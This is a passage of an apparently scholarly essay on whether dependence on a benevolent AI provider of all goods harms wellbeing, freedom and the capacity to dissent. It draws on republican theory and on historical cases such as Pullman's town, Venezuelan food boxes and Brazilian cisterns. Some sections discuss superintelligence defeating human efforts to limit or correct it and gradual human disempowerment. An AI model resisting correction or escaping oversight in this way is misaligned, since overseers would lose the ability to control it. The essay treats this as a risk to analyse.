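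A provider couldn't deliver that extra value by sending a finished box, however well it knew the household's tastes, but it could send a kit. The builders hadn't chosen or designed the box and didn't need one, so the extra 30 cents at which they valued it came from making something, not from deciding or being needed. The effect disappeared if people took apart what they had made or weren't allowed to finish it. Builders also wrongly expected others to value their work as highly as they did, so some of the extra value may have come from that mistake.

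People don't enjoy all the work they do for themselves. In a 2004 study, Kahneman and colleagues asked 909 employed women in Texas to rate how they had felt during the previous day. Housework was among the least enjoyable activities, and cooking was in the middle. In a 2017 experiment by Whillans and colleagues, 60 working adults in Vancouver were happier after spending $40 on something that saved them time than after spending it on a material purchase. Many families would therefore be glad to hand over the ironing, at least while they were short of time. If an AI met all their needs, they would have far more time, and baking might feel less like a chore.

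Studies of gardening have had more promising results. Litt and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 291 adults in the Denver area to receive a community garden plot or join a waiting list. The gardeners ate more fibre, exercised more and became less stressed and anxious. They also met their neighbours, so growing food may not have been the main cause. Ambrose and colleagues (2020) found that residents of Minneapolis and Saint Paul who grew vegetables were happier while gardening than those who grew ornamental plants. Perhaps producing something useful is more satisfying, even when it is easy to buy.

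People who live largely from their own production can be content with very little money. Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in 19 Indigenous and local communities around the world, many of whom had hardly any cash income. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, close to the average in rich countries. The survey shows that people can do well without wages or much shopping, but not that self-provision made them content, since they may also have had closer ties with their relatives and the land. They were also very different from recipients of complete provision, because their families depended on what they grew, caught and built.

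A provider could preserve many of the benefits of making things by supplying tools, land and materials and letting each household decide which chores to keep. It still could not make home-grown potatoes necessary without withholding food. A gardener who enjoys digging would lose little, but one who was proud of feeding her family would lose that source of pride because they would no longer need what she grows.

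### When nobody needs anyone's work

Everyone in these studies lived in a society that depended on human work. Retirees could feel that they had done their share, and lottery winners went back to employers who wanted them. Volunteers helped people who would otherwise have had less help, and mothers at home looked after children who needed them. Chan and colleagues write that perhaps the most serious limitation of their evidence is that it comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies, whose attitudes to work may not last.

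Landed aristocrats may be the nearest historical case. Other people cooked, cleaned and farmed for them, and *Book Review* imagines a typical British aristocrat as reasonably happy with his newspaper, his dog and his novels. But he owned the land, and his servants and tenants depended on him. His leisure also gave him status, partly because most people couldn't afford it. A household provided for by an AI would have as much free time as he did, but nobody would depend on that household, and everyone else would have just as much leisure.

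Most of the long-term unemployed Germans who became more satisfied when they retired had earlier worked for years. To draw a pension early because of unemployment, they needed at least 15 years in the public pension system. A child born into a world where AI met every need would have no job to look back on. She might not miss working, just as most people today don't miss hunting for their food, or she might spend her life looking for something that only she could do.

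## Whether dependence on a benevolent AI is itself a loss of freedom

A family with plenty of worthwhile things to do might still live in a home that an AI provider could take back at any time. Some philosophers think this power alone would make the family less free, even if the provider never used it or wanted to. They call being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control "domination".

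### Freedom as non-domination

Many people think of freedom as non-interference, meaning you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), a rival idea called republican liberty emerged in the second half of the twentieth century among philosophers who thought Berlin had overlooked an important kind of unfreedom. The name refers to the Roman republic, not to any modern party.

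Its best-known defender, Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that the Romans contrasted a free person with a slave, who depended on a master's will. A kind master might let the slave do whatever he liked, but he was still a slave. Pettit proposed in 1997 that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- It is able to interfere with the other.
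- It can do so arbitrarily.
- The interference would affect choices that the other could otherwise make.

Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. It is "arbitrary" if the person affected has no control over it, whether or not it is random or foolish. Pettit later replaced the term with "uncontrolled". He is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs.

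Interference and domination can each occur without the other. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes a man who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, telling her to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. If she kept the key on her own initiative, even out of kindness, she would dominate him.

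| Case | Interference | Domination |
|---|---|---|
| A kind master lets a slave do as he likes | No | Yes |
| A friend withholds the key on the drinker's instructions | Yes | No |
| An AI provider grants every request but could refuse any of them | No | Yes, unless the household controls its power to refuse |
| An AI provider refuses to send wine under a rule that the household made and can cancel | Yes | No |

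Pettit also offers an "eyeball test" of how much protection people need. They have enough if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power. A brave slave fails the test because he still has good reason to fear his master, while a timid citizen may pass if his fear has no such basis. The protection need not be complete. Pettit thinks it can sometimes be enough that a rich man holds back from bullying his neighbours because they would shun him.

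### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if they were kind to us. He has in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every area. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks the argument into premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

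1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The fourth premise is the one that friendliness might seem to refute, and Sparrow considers three ways it could do so.

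One objection to the claim that dependence on a benevolent AI is a loss of freedom is that such an AI would interfere only when this was in our interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because power used for our good is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

Another defence of rule by a benevolent AI is that it would ask us what we wanted and then carry out our wishes. Sparrow answers that listening is not enough, and that citizens must be able to stop a government that fails to convince them and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power.

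Perhaps a benevolent AI could be built so that it never wanted to harm us. Sparrow thinks we would still be at its mercy as long as it could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were incapable of acting against us, presumably because its design ruled out the desire. He doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with this limit would be a genuine agent. Fixing its goals permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests turned out to differ from ours.

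Republican theory may leave more room for this last possibility than Sparrow does. As Simpson notes, Pettit has allowed that an internal restraint can prevent domination if it makes someone unable to interfere, as a phobia does. A moral conviction isn't enough, because people can act against their convictions. A provider that was unable to form a plan to evict a family might therefore not dominate the family. But a company that could retrain the provider would have the power to evict them.

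Sparrow also expects people to pander to a friendly AI, as dogs try to please their owners. They would have little reason to pander to a reliably benevolent provider, since it would not punish rudeness. If Mara knew this, she might pass the eyeball test even though the provider met all three conditions for domination. But she would need very good evidence, because she would have no remedy if she were wrong.

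A provider can dominate people without being superintelligent. A fairly ordinary AI system could do so if it controlled a city's only food supply and nobody could overrule it. A brilliant system that could only give advice would have much less power over the residents' access to food.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck points out that the same argument would give us reason to hope that God does not exist. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and free from irrational influences. Such a God would know what was best and always do it, so it would be perfectly good. But it could also interfere in anyone's life on its own judgement, and nobody could overthrow it. Even Sparrow's doubt about agency seems to apply, since a perfectly good God can't want anything evil, though believers do not usually conclude that God is not an agent.

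Anyone who would welcome such a God must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first, at least if it means that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humanity becomes decadent and fearful, and decides to attack alien civilisations before they can threaten its comforts. The attack goes ahead if humanity's AI can't act against human interests, but an AI that can do so prevents the slaughter. Luck thinks the second future is better, although people in it are less free. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us when stopping us would be right.

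Luck compares domination by a friendly AI with raising children. He cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents need some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy. Luck accepts that adults are different and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

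His argument shows that something else may matter more than freedom, but not that people under such an AI would be free. It also supports much less than complete provision, because an AI could prevent a massacre without controlling anyone's housing or meals, just as the police can stop a stabbing without controlling the attacker's. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he would regard this as a threat.

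The comparison with God is also weaker for a real provider, because Swinburne's conception of God includes goodness, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how the super-AI works, and even more so if we don't. The danger is easiest to see when we don't, because people who can't understand a system can't easily tell whether it is dominating them for the right reasons. Understanding it would help them recognise a bad decision but wouldn't by itself let them stop one.

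### Whether the problem is power or inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about subordination, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy, rather than domination. Pettit compares the two using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife Nora. If Torvald had only goodwill towards her and regretted his power, he would no longer subordinate her on Kolodny's account, but he would still dominate her on Pettit's because he could change his mind.

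On Kolodny's account, only human beings can subordinate one another, so an AI provider could not be anybody's superior. Depending on an AI might then be less objectionable than depending on a lord or a rich uncle. But Kolodny also observes that there are people behind the state's robes and badges. There might likewise be owners, engineers and ministers behind an AI provider, and recipients could be subordinate to them.

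Pettit allows for dominators that are not individual people. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. An AI that plans deliveries for millions of households seems to qualify. If it were only a tool, whoever directed it would have the power, so the machine's lack of a will would not by itself free households from domination.

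### Whether a tiny risk of interference matters

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, think that freedom depends on how likely interference is. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* similarly objects that a rogue police officer or a mugger could attack any of us, but it is implausible to call everyone unfree for that reason.

Suppose that each year Mara's employer has a 2% chance of sacking her for something she says, and a benevolent provider has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking away her home. The provider is 2,000 times less likely to interfere, so if only probability matters, she may well be freer relying on it than on her employer. Carter and Kramer can also explain why real masters usually make people less free. A slave who has to flatter his master to avoid a beating can't both speak his mind and stay safe. Mara could do both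 if keeping her home didn't depend on flattering the provider.

Pettit replies that critics confuse two kinds of possibility. The possibility that somebody will one day acquire power over you should worry you only as much as it is likely. But when someone already has that power, you have a further complaint, however unlikely they are to use it. Pettit has also argued that if only the likelihood of interference mattered, slaves could free themselves by "cozying up to the powerful" (quoted in Simpson). That seems absurd, because needing to ingratiate yourself is a sign that you are not free.

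This last argument is weaker against a provider that flattery can't influence. So someone who sees nothing wrong with a power that will almost certainly stay unused may remain unconvinced that such a provider reduces freedom.

But people would also have to know that the risk was tiny. If a single fault could turn a provider against all its recipients at once, ten years of good service would count as only ten yearly trials, even if it served a billion people. At 95% confidence, ten years without such a fault rules out only a yearly risk above about 26%. Testing and inspecting the system could give better evidence if people understood it well enough to interpret the results. Recipients who have to trust a provider because they can't check it have a practical reason to want control, whichever theory of freedom they accept.

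### Whether anyone could be free from domination

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave depends on the kind masters' goodwill. If all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill, but two of them would have to change their minds before he was in danger.

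Ordinary citizens are in a similar position. In Simpson's example, a Dalit (a member of a group once called "untouchable") draws water from a village well where his neighbours might formerly have lynched him. They have since abandoned caste prejudice, but only their convictions stop them from attacking him together. Simpson argues that if a kind master's goodwill doesn't make a slave free, the neighbours' goodwill can't make this man free either. Only other people could protect him, and they could gang up on him too. Kolodny similarly objects that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they are strong enough to dominate any individual.

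Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, describe a dilemma. If the mere possibility of coordinating against officials gives people control over them, then the same possibility lets countless groups dominate others. If that possibility isn't enough, it is unclear how the people can control the government.

Pettit answers that a collection of people has no power as a group until its members know that they could act together. Racist customers in a café dominate someone who walks in if each knows that the rest would back him up, but not if they are strangers with no such understanding. Citizens can jointly control a government because elections, courts and rights of protest give them ready-made plans for doing so, but they have no such plan for persecuting one person. Similarly, the rules of the road let drivers avoid collisions together but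 don't enable them to attack cyclists together. Pettit's answer is less reassuring in Simpson's village, where people may remember how their parents acted together and so know that they could do the same.

Even if Simpson is right, an AI provider is a worse case than a crowd of neighbours, because it already has the organisation, information and supplies. Pettit also thinks domination comes in degrees, so republicans can try to reduce it even if they can't end it.

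Dividing the provider's power might help. Suppose each of Simpson's three kind masters has an independent 1% chance of turning hostile this year. The chance that at least two do so is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single master who could act alone. Bales (2024) suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems could develop institutions that limit one another's power over people. But three copies of one model might all fail for the same reason, which would bring the risk back to nearly 1%.

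Simpson concludes that freedom partly depends on other people's virtue. If so, an AI provider's benevolence might also contribute to freedom. But a citizen relies on the goodwill of thousands of people who also need one another's help, and a few of them can turn hostile without ruining her. An AI that provided everything she needed would need nothing from her, and she would depend on its goodwill lasting.

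### What would count as control over a provider

People under someone's direction are not always powerless. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who sets the players' training with their consent and for their benefit. The players can also leave the team, but a family with no other source of food has no equivalent option.

Pettit distinguishes three powers that citizens must restrain if the state is not to dominate them, and an AI provider might have all three.

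| Power | How an AI provider might have it | What could restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Corralling: keeping people inside the system | Nobody can live without its goods | A right to take cash instead, and other suppliers to spend it with |
| Discriminatory: treating similar people differently at will | It gives one family a better flat than another without having to justify this | General rules, and independent courts that can overturn its decisions |
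| Discretionary: choosing the rules at will | It decides how to share out scarce flats and medical care | Elections, public challenges and a mandate that expires unless people renew it |

Personalisation makes discrimination harder to detect. If the provider treats every household differently by design, Mara can't easily tell whether it refused her a music studio for a good reason. Pettit thinks people who lose out from a public decision should have good reason to blame tough luck rather than anyone's ill will. A provider could meet this standard by allocating studios through a published rule or a lottery, while still tailoring everybody's meals.

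Someone must also be able to enforce these restraints. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could do so against a superintelligence with a limited role in government. Rost compares such a system with a central bank, which publishes its reasoning, answers questions from legislators and can have its leaders removed. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work, but they all require overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Rost argues that the checks would all fail together against a system far more capable than its overseers.

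The difficulty depends on what the provider supplies. Mara knows when her flat is cold, however advanced the heating system is, and a court could order the provider to fix it, but she may not know whether a 20-year plan for her health is a good one. Rost suggests restricting a superintelligence to areas where people can assess the results, which would more readily allow an AI to run the heating than to decide what careers people should have.

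People would also need to be able to withdraw the provider's authority. Rost finds three ways to ensure that a superintelligence would accept this, none of them satisfactory. It might value correction, but getting it to do so is part of the unsolved problem of giving AI the right goals. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the superintelligence he set out to consider. He leaves open whether an AI might decide for itself to accept correction because human trust helped it govern well. Even then, on a strict republican view, people would depend on its willingness to obey.

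Keeping the AI weak is a more promising solution for an AI provider than for Rost's superintelligence, because a system that plans meals and repairs does not need access to weapons, control over its own servers or the ability to outwit a government. Its designers could leave these out, though the service might be somewhat worse as a result.

An off switch is of little use, though, if nobody else can do the provider's work. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* describes a scenario in which people have lost all their skills and depend entirely on systems that only a few architects direct. If a city had food for a week and needed six months to reopen its farms and shops, its council could vote to dismiss the provider, but the food would run out long before the farms and shops reopened. To be able to replace the provider, the city would have to maintain food stocks, trained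 people and perhaps a second provider, even in years when these seemed a waste of money.

People can also lose control without anyone seizing power. Rost describes how legislatures might give a successful system more and more tasks, how an emergency might push it beyond its mandate, and how vague boundaries between tasks might let its role grow. Voters could approve every step from a mixed arrangement to complete provision and still be unable to restrain the provider at the end. Rost thinks better institutions could limit this expansion, but that nobody yet has a theory of what it would mean to control an agent that permanently outperforms us.

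Collective control isn't enough for an individual either. Ten million voters might be able to dismiss a provider, but Mara can't get her boiler repaired with her one vote. She needs a right of appeal, or money to pay someone else to fix it.

### Employers and landlords

The republican test also counts against many of the arrangements that a provider would replace. Pettit describes an employer who could sack an employee for speaking out about politics. Even if he lets her speak freely at election time, she speaks only with his permission. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will has similar power over the tenant's home. Sparrow notes that many women and employees already know what it is like to have to anticipate a powerful person's wishes.

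Competition reduces this power when people can easily go elsewhere. A grocer who dislikes Mara can't deny her food if there are ten other shops nearby. The refugees in Kalobeyei whose grocer had taken their payment card as security for a debt were much more exposed to this power, even though they too bought their food from a shop. Moving home or changing jobs is much harder than changing grocers, so landlords and employers can dominate people even in a competitive market.

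Secure provision can therefore make people freer. Pettit supports welfare laws partly because they stop others from using a person's need to pressure her into a contract that puts her under their power. A woman with a guaranteed flat and enough to eat can leave a bullying boss or a controlling husband. But she must have an enforceable right to these things, because if the provider can cancel them at will, she is under the provider's power instead.

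An AI that provided everything a family needs would hold powers that markets divide. At present, a family's employer, landlord and doctor are usually different people, and none of them can take away everything, as an uncontrolled AI provider could. But a tenant might be freer with an AI provider bound by law than with a landlord who could evict her on a month's notice, especially if she could also choose to take her share of what the AI provides in cash.

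A household on a public dividend may also be dominated, because whoever pays the dividend could stop paying it. But the household can protect itself somewhat by saving. If it saved 10 of its 100 credits every week for two years, it would have 1,040 credits, enough to go on spending 90 a week for more than 11 weeks after the payments stopped. In that time it could look for work, appeal to a court or move in with relatives. Under complete provision, it would have only the supplies left at home.

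## How dependence on one provider affects the capacity to dissent

A provider's unused power may discourage people from dissenting, whether or not it makes them unfree. The capacity to dissent is the ability to oppose those in power without risking one's livelihood. Someone who gets her home, meals and medicine from one source could lose that capacity even if nobody ever threatens her.

### How people can fall silent without a threat

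Suppose Mara wants to start a petition against the AI provider's plan to close her neighbourhood's music hall. She might hesitate for several reasons that build on one another:

1. Everything she lives on comes from the provider.
2. She can't get it anywhere else.
3. The provider, or whoever directs it, decides what each household receives.
4. It keeps records, so it will know that she started the petition.
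5. She has asked for a bigger flat and can't tell what will influence the decision.

If a neighbour signed an earlier petition and then waited two years for a repair, people may suspect punishment even if the delay was a coincidence. But Mara would have less to fear if she could rent a flat elsewhere, if a lottery allocated the larger flats, or if she could sign in secret.

Writers first described this problem in states that employed everyone. Leon Trotsky, the exiled Soviet revolutionary, wrote in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation". The old rule that people who don't work don't eat had become "who does not obey shall not eat". Hayek quoted him in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and argued that an authority running the whole economy would have "control of the means for all our ends", including political ends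 such as printing a leaflet or hiring a hall. Hayek feared what would happen if people had only one source for what they needed, but he did not object to guaranteeing everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing.

The economist Milton Friedman discussed the Hollywood blacklist in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). The studios agreed in 1947 not to employ suspected communists, but some blacklisted writers went on selling scripts under false names, and one of them won an Academy Award as "Robert Rich". Friedman doubted that they would have found work if the government had owned the studios. He also pointed out that people who buy bread don't know whether a communist grew the wheat. An AI provider, however, would know who received its bread. The blacklist also counts against Friedman to some extent, because competing employers acted together and many of the people on it lost their careers.

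### Leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). The possibility of leaving often gives a complaint more weight. But Hirschman also noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers who might have demanded better trains switched to lorries.

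A provider that everyone had to use would keep its most demanding customers, who might campaign for improvements that helped everybody. This is a serious argument for a single provider, but it works only if people can complain safely.

Marriage offers some evidence about what happens when one person depends on another. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages but did not make satisfied wives more likely to divorce. Having their own income seems to have made it possible for these women to leave without giving them a reason to, though some may have found jobs because they already planned to leave. In research on divorces after the age of 50, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average and men's by 21%. A wife who expects such a loss has less bargaining power, even if her husband never mentions money.

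### Pullman's model town

The town of Pullman, near Chicago, is an unusually close precedent for a provider that thinks of itself as benevolent. George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, started building it for his workers in 1880. It had brick houses with gas and running water, a park, a library and a theatre. His company owned all of it, and no worker could buy a home there. The economist Richard Ely visited and, in an 1885 article in *Harper's*, called the town a "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism" and wrote that residents were afraid to speak openly.

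During the depression that began in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower rents. In May 1894 a committee of workers complained, and the company then laid off three of the committee's members. Managers said there was no work for them, but the other workers took the layoffs as punishment and went on strike.

The Pullman workers dissented although one company controlled both their jobs and their homes, so dependence doesn't always silence people. But they had two advantages that a household dependent on an AI for everything would lack. They could stop working, and they belonged to the American Railway Union, most of whose members did not live in Pullman's houses. Its members refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, which stopped much of the rail traffic west of Chicago. The strike collapsed after President Cleveland sent in troops, and the company rehired workers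 only if they gave up the union. In 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the company to sell the houses.

The social reformer Jane Addams, who had tried to arrange a settlement, compared Pullman to King Lear in her essay *A Modern Lear* (1912). Like Lear, he had given generously and expected gratitude. She thought he had grown so used to being a benefactor that he could no longer deal with his workers as equals. He wanted them to be clean, sober and thrifty, but did nothing to encourage the virtues people need to act together.

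An AI provider might not have Pullman's wounded pride, but Addams's second criticism is harder to avoid. A provider could look after each person's health, talents and moods and still leave people with no practice in organising.

### Food boxes and identity cards in Venezuela

*Coercive Distribution* (Michael Albertus, Sofia Fenner and Dan Slater, 2018) argues that authoritarian governments hand out land, housing and food to make people dependent as well as to win their gratitude. Under Mexico's land reform, for example, the ruling party for decades gave peasants land that they could farm but not legally sell or mortgage, so many relied on the state for credit.

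In Venezuela, the government has sold subsidised food boxes through local committees since 2016. Rodríguez (2024), in *How Clientelism Works*, explains how these committees can find out people's politics without seeing their ballots. Pro-government organisations choose most committee members, and each distributor typically serves no more than 15 families. The same organisations bring people to government rallies, so they know who refused to come. One committee member said that opponents "shouldn't ask for the bags".

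An electronic identity card called the Fatherland Card made such records more powerful. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold, 2018) describes how the government used the card during the October 2017 regional elections. The government set up booths called Red Points beside polling stations, where people could renew the card that gave them access to food. Some voters said they had to leave their cards at the booth until they had voted. In the late afternoon, officials could see who had not renewed their cards and contact them. The government won 18 of 23 states despite hyperinflation and food shortages.

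Penfold thinks the cards and booths best explain the result, but his evidence is limited. The accounts of what happened at the booths are anecdotal, and he could not rule out ballot stuffing. In a telephone survey of 1,200 people, 31% of opposition supporters who used the card had voted for the government, but the survey team worked for the opposition.

According to CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* (2018), a commentary from an American research institute, 83% of President Maduro's voters called the boxes their main source of food, compared with 14% of independents. Rodríguez shows that such a gap can arise even if officials don't reward loyalty. If they offer everybody the same box in return for a promise to vote for the government, supporters lose nothing by promising, but some opponents refuse, so supporters receive more food.

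To find out whom the government targeted, Rodríguez compared Barinas with Apure, a similar neighbouring state where the November 2021 election was also close. The opposition was ahead in the count in Barinas, but the Supreme Court unexpectedly ordered a new election there for January 2022. Apure did not vote again. Rodríguez analysed a survey of 2,500 heads of households in the two states about the boxes they had received before and after the court's decision.

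After adjusting for other differences, he found that the second campaign raised the odds of getting a box in Barinas almost fourfold compared with Apure. The raw share of families receiving boxes rose less in Barinas than in Apure, so this overall effect depends on the adjustments. The pattern was clearer among people who had voted for moderate third parties. In Barinas, they got about 26% more boxes than government voters, while supporters of the main opposition got about as many as government voters. The government seems to have used food to win over people who might change sides, rather than to punish its opponents.

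It lost anyway, by 14 percentage points. Venezuelans could take the food and vote as they liked, partly because their ballots were secret and partly because the boxes made up only about 7% of an average household's food consumption by value. A family that relied on one provider for everything would risk far more by dissenting.

People who dissent openly have less protection than those who vote in secret, because open dissent leaves a record. In 2004 the Venezuelan government circulated a list of the people who had signed a legal petition to remove President Hugo Chávez. Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2011) matched the list to household surveys and found that signers' earnings later fell by about 5% and that signers were slightly less likely to have a job.

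### When rulers no longer need their people

People who depend on a government become easier to control, and the government may also need them less. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments attentive to citizens. The paper describes how AI could remove this need. A government could tax AI companies instead of workers, and automate the police and the army, whose human members can refuse to fire on a crowd. It could also use AI to predict and prevent protests.

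Paying people out of the new wealth would not restore their influence. If most citizens live on money or goods from the state, they lose all economic power over the state, which gains economic power over them. This can happen without anyone planning it, and each step may bring real benefits, such as less crime and better public services.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, voters would have more time to protect themselves while governments still needed them.

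Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest existing test of how dependence on one provider affects dissent. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of the government's income is rent from a natural resource instead of tax. According to *Taxes in the Time of Revolution*, studies comparing countries since the 1970s have linked such income to authoritarian rule.

But countries differ in many other ways, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that an effect appears from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil revenue from foreign companies. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends partly on whether a country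 has strong institutions before the money arrives and on who controls it.

A provider can decide to give less, as the Gulf monarchies have. For decades they supplied citizens with cheap fuel, electricity and water, and many of them with comfortable state jobs. Krane's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* reports that at least nine Middle Eastern governments have since cut energy subsidies. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain also introduced a 5% sales tax. These changes surprised many scholars, who had seen the subsidies as part of a bargain in which citizens accepted little say in politics.

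Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes the subsidy cuts as "quietly succeeding", in contrast to the unrest that followed similar cuts in Ecuador. Chan and colleagues, citing Krane, write that when people objected, the authorities often responded with repression and new limits on civic life. Fear may therefore explain some of the quiet. People who accept benefits in place of a political voice may later have no means of defending those benefits.

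### Water tanks in north-east Brazil

*Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) directly tests whether people become more politically independent when they are less exposed to hardship. The study took place in the dry north-east of Brazil, where clientelism, the exchange of benefits for political support, is common. In 2012, an election year, 21% of respondents asked a local candidate for private help, most often with health care or water. Politicians granted about half of these requests.

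The researchers compare such arrangements to insurance, with political support as the premium. A voter supports a politician at every election and asks for help when a child falls ill or the well runs dry. Someone with another form of protection should ask for help less often and be less willing to support the politician in return.

To test this, they selected 1,308 households without reliable drinking water, in 425 groups of neighbours. In 189 randomly chosen groups, each participating household was to receive a concrete cistern that collected rain from its roof and held 16,000 litres. Building began in January 2012, and the country elected its mayors that October.

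Because votes were secret, the researchers could not see how any one person voted. But for most participants, they knew which electronic voting machine the person had to use. They compared machines in the same polling place, where chance determined how many of the participants at each machine belonged to households chosen for a cistern.

| Outcome | Level without the programme | Change among people chosen for a cistern |
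|---|---|---|
| Asked a politician for private help | 17.7% | −3.0 percentage points |
| The same, among people who talked to a local politician at least monthly | 28.5% | −10.9 points |
| Voted for a mayor seeking re-election | About 45% (all voters at these machines) | −10.1 points |

People also asked for less of other things, so needing less water does not fully explain the fall in requests. They asked their families, friends and local charities for no less help, so they seem to have become more independent of politicians in particular. The challengers gained about as many votes as the mayors lost. People with cisterns did not think worse of their mayor's honesty or competence, and campaigners visited them just as often.

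These figures probably understate the effect of owning a cistern, because by the end of 2012 about a third of the chosen households were still waiting for theirs and a fifth of the others had got one elsewhere. The voting result is less certain than the fall in requests. It comes from 21 municipalities where the mayor ran again. In a wider sample of 39, which included places where the mayor's political group ran without the mayor, the estimated loss was 7.6 points and no longer significant at the 5% level.

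Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023), in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, re-analysed the data and reproduced the main results. They questioned the evidence that clientelism explained those results, because the results for people close to politicians were no longer statistically significant when they defined closeness as more frequent contact. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues replied in a *Response* that the results for this group also hold under a stricter definition, and Ma and colleagues found the reply convincing.

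Like a food box, the cistern was a gift that recipients had not earned. But a foreign development agency had paid for it, local politicians had no say in who got one, and no mayor could take it away later. A full cistern could supply a family of four for 200 days if each person used 20 litres a day. During the drought, many families still needed water trucks to fill their cisterns, but they could wait longer between deliveries.

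The trial is only partly relevant to complete provision. It built an average of 14 cisterns per municipality of about 49,000 people, so politicians had no reason to change their methods. Voting for a challenger in secret is also a mild form of dissent. Still, the trial is strong evidence that what people receive matters less for their independence than whether someone can later withhold it.

### Grants and cash paid by rule

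Help from a government can have the same effect if recipients don't have to keep asking for it. In Uganda, the government gave groups of young people one-off grants worth nearly $400 per person to start businesses, choosing the groups at random from 535 that were eligible. The grants raised recipients' earnings considerably. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018) found that recipients became more likely to join, campaign for and vote for the opposition, and did not reward the ruling party. The researchers suggest that people with a secure income are freer to show their real opinions.

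Regular payments need not create political dependence, provided that local politicians can't decide who gets them. Brazil's Bolsa Família paid poor families according to national rules. Anderson Frey (2019) compared municipalities that received different amounts because of how the programme set its targets, and found that more cash weakened sitting mayors and made local elections more competitive. In Mexico, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) found no increase in votes for the ruling party from a similar programme, Progresa, after correcting errors in the data. An early analysis had suggested that there was one.

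All these people could also earn money, and the rules on payments to families constrained only local politicians. If an AI provider supplied everything, whoever wrote the national rules would still have great power over everyone. But the evidence counts against the idea that public support by itself makes people obedient.

### If the provider never punishes anyone

A benevolent provider would not take away Mara's flat for starting a petition. She might still worry that it would, or that a future government would use its records differently. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to show how even a little fear can make a large difference. Suppose 100 people are unhappy about the closure of the music hall. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, a third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are protesting. If a rumour about the provider's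 records makes each of them want one more companion than before, nobody will go first and the protest will not happen.

The provider would then see 100 people sitting at home and might conclude that they didn't mind. It would lack information it needed to serve them well, because they were afraid to object.

Records of what people do can deter them even from lawful activities that nobody has threatened to punish. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell suddenly after June 2013, when the press revealed how much internet traffic the American government was collecting. Penney measured reading rather than protest, but people who avoid looking up a sensitive topic are unlikely to protest about it.

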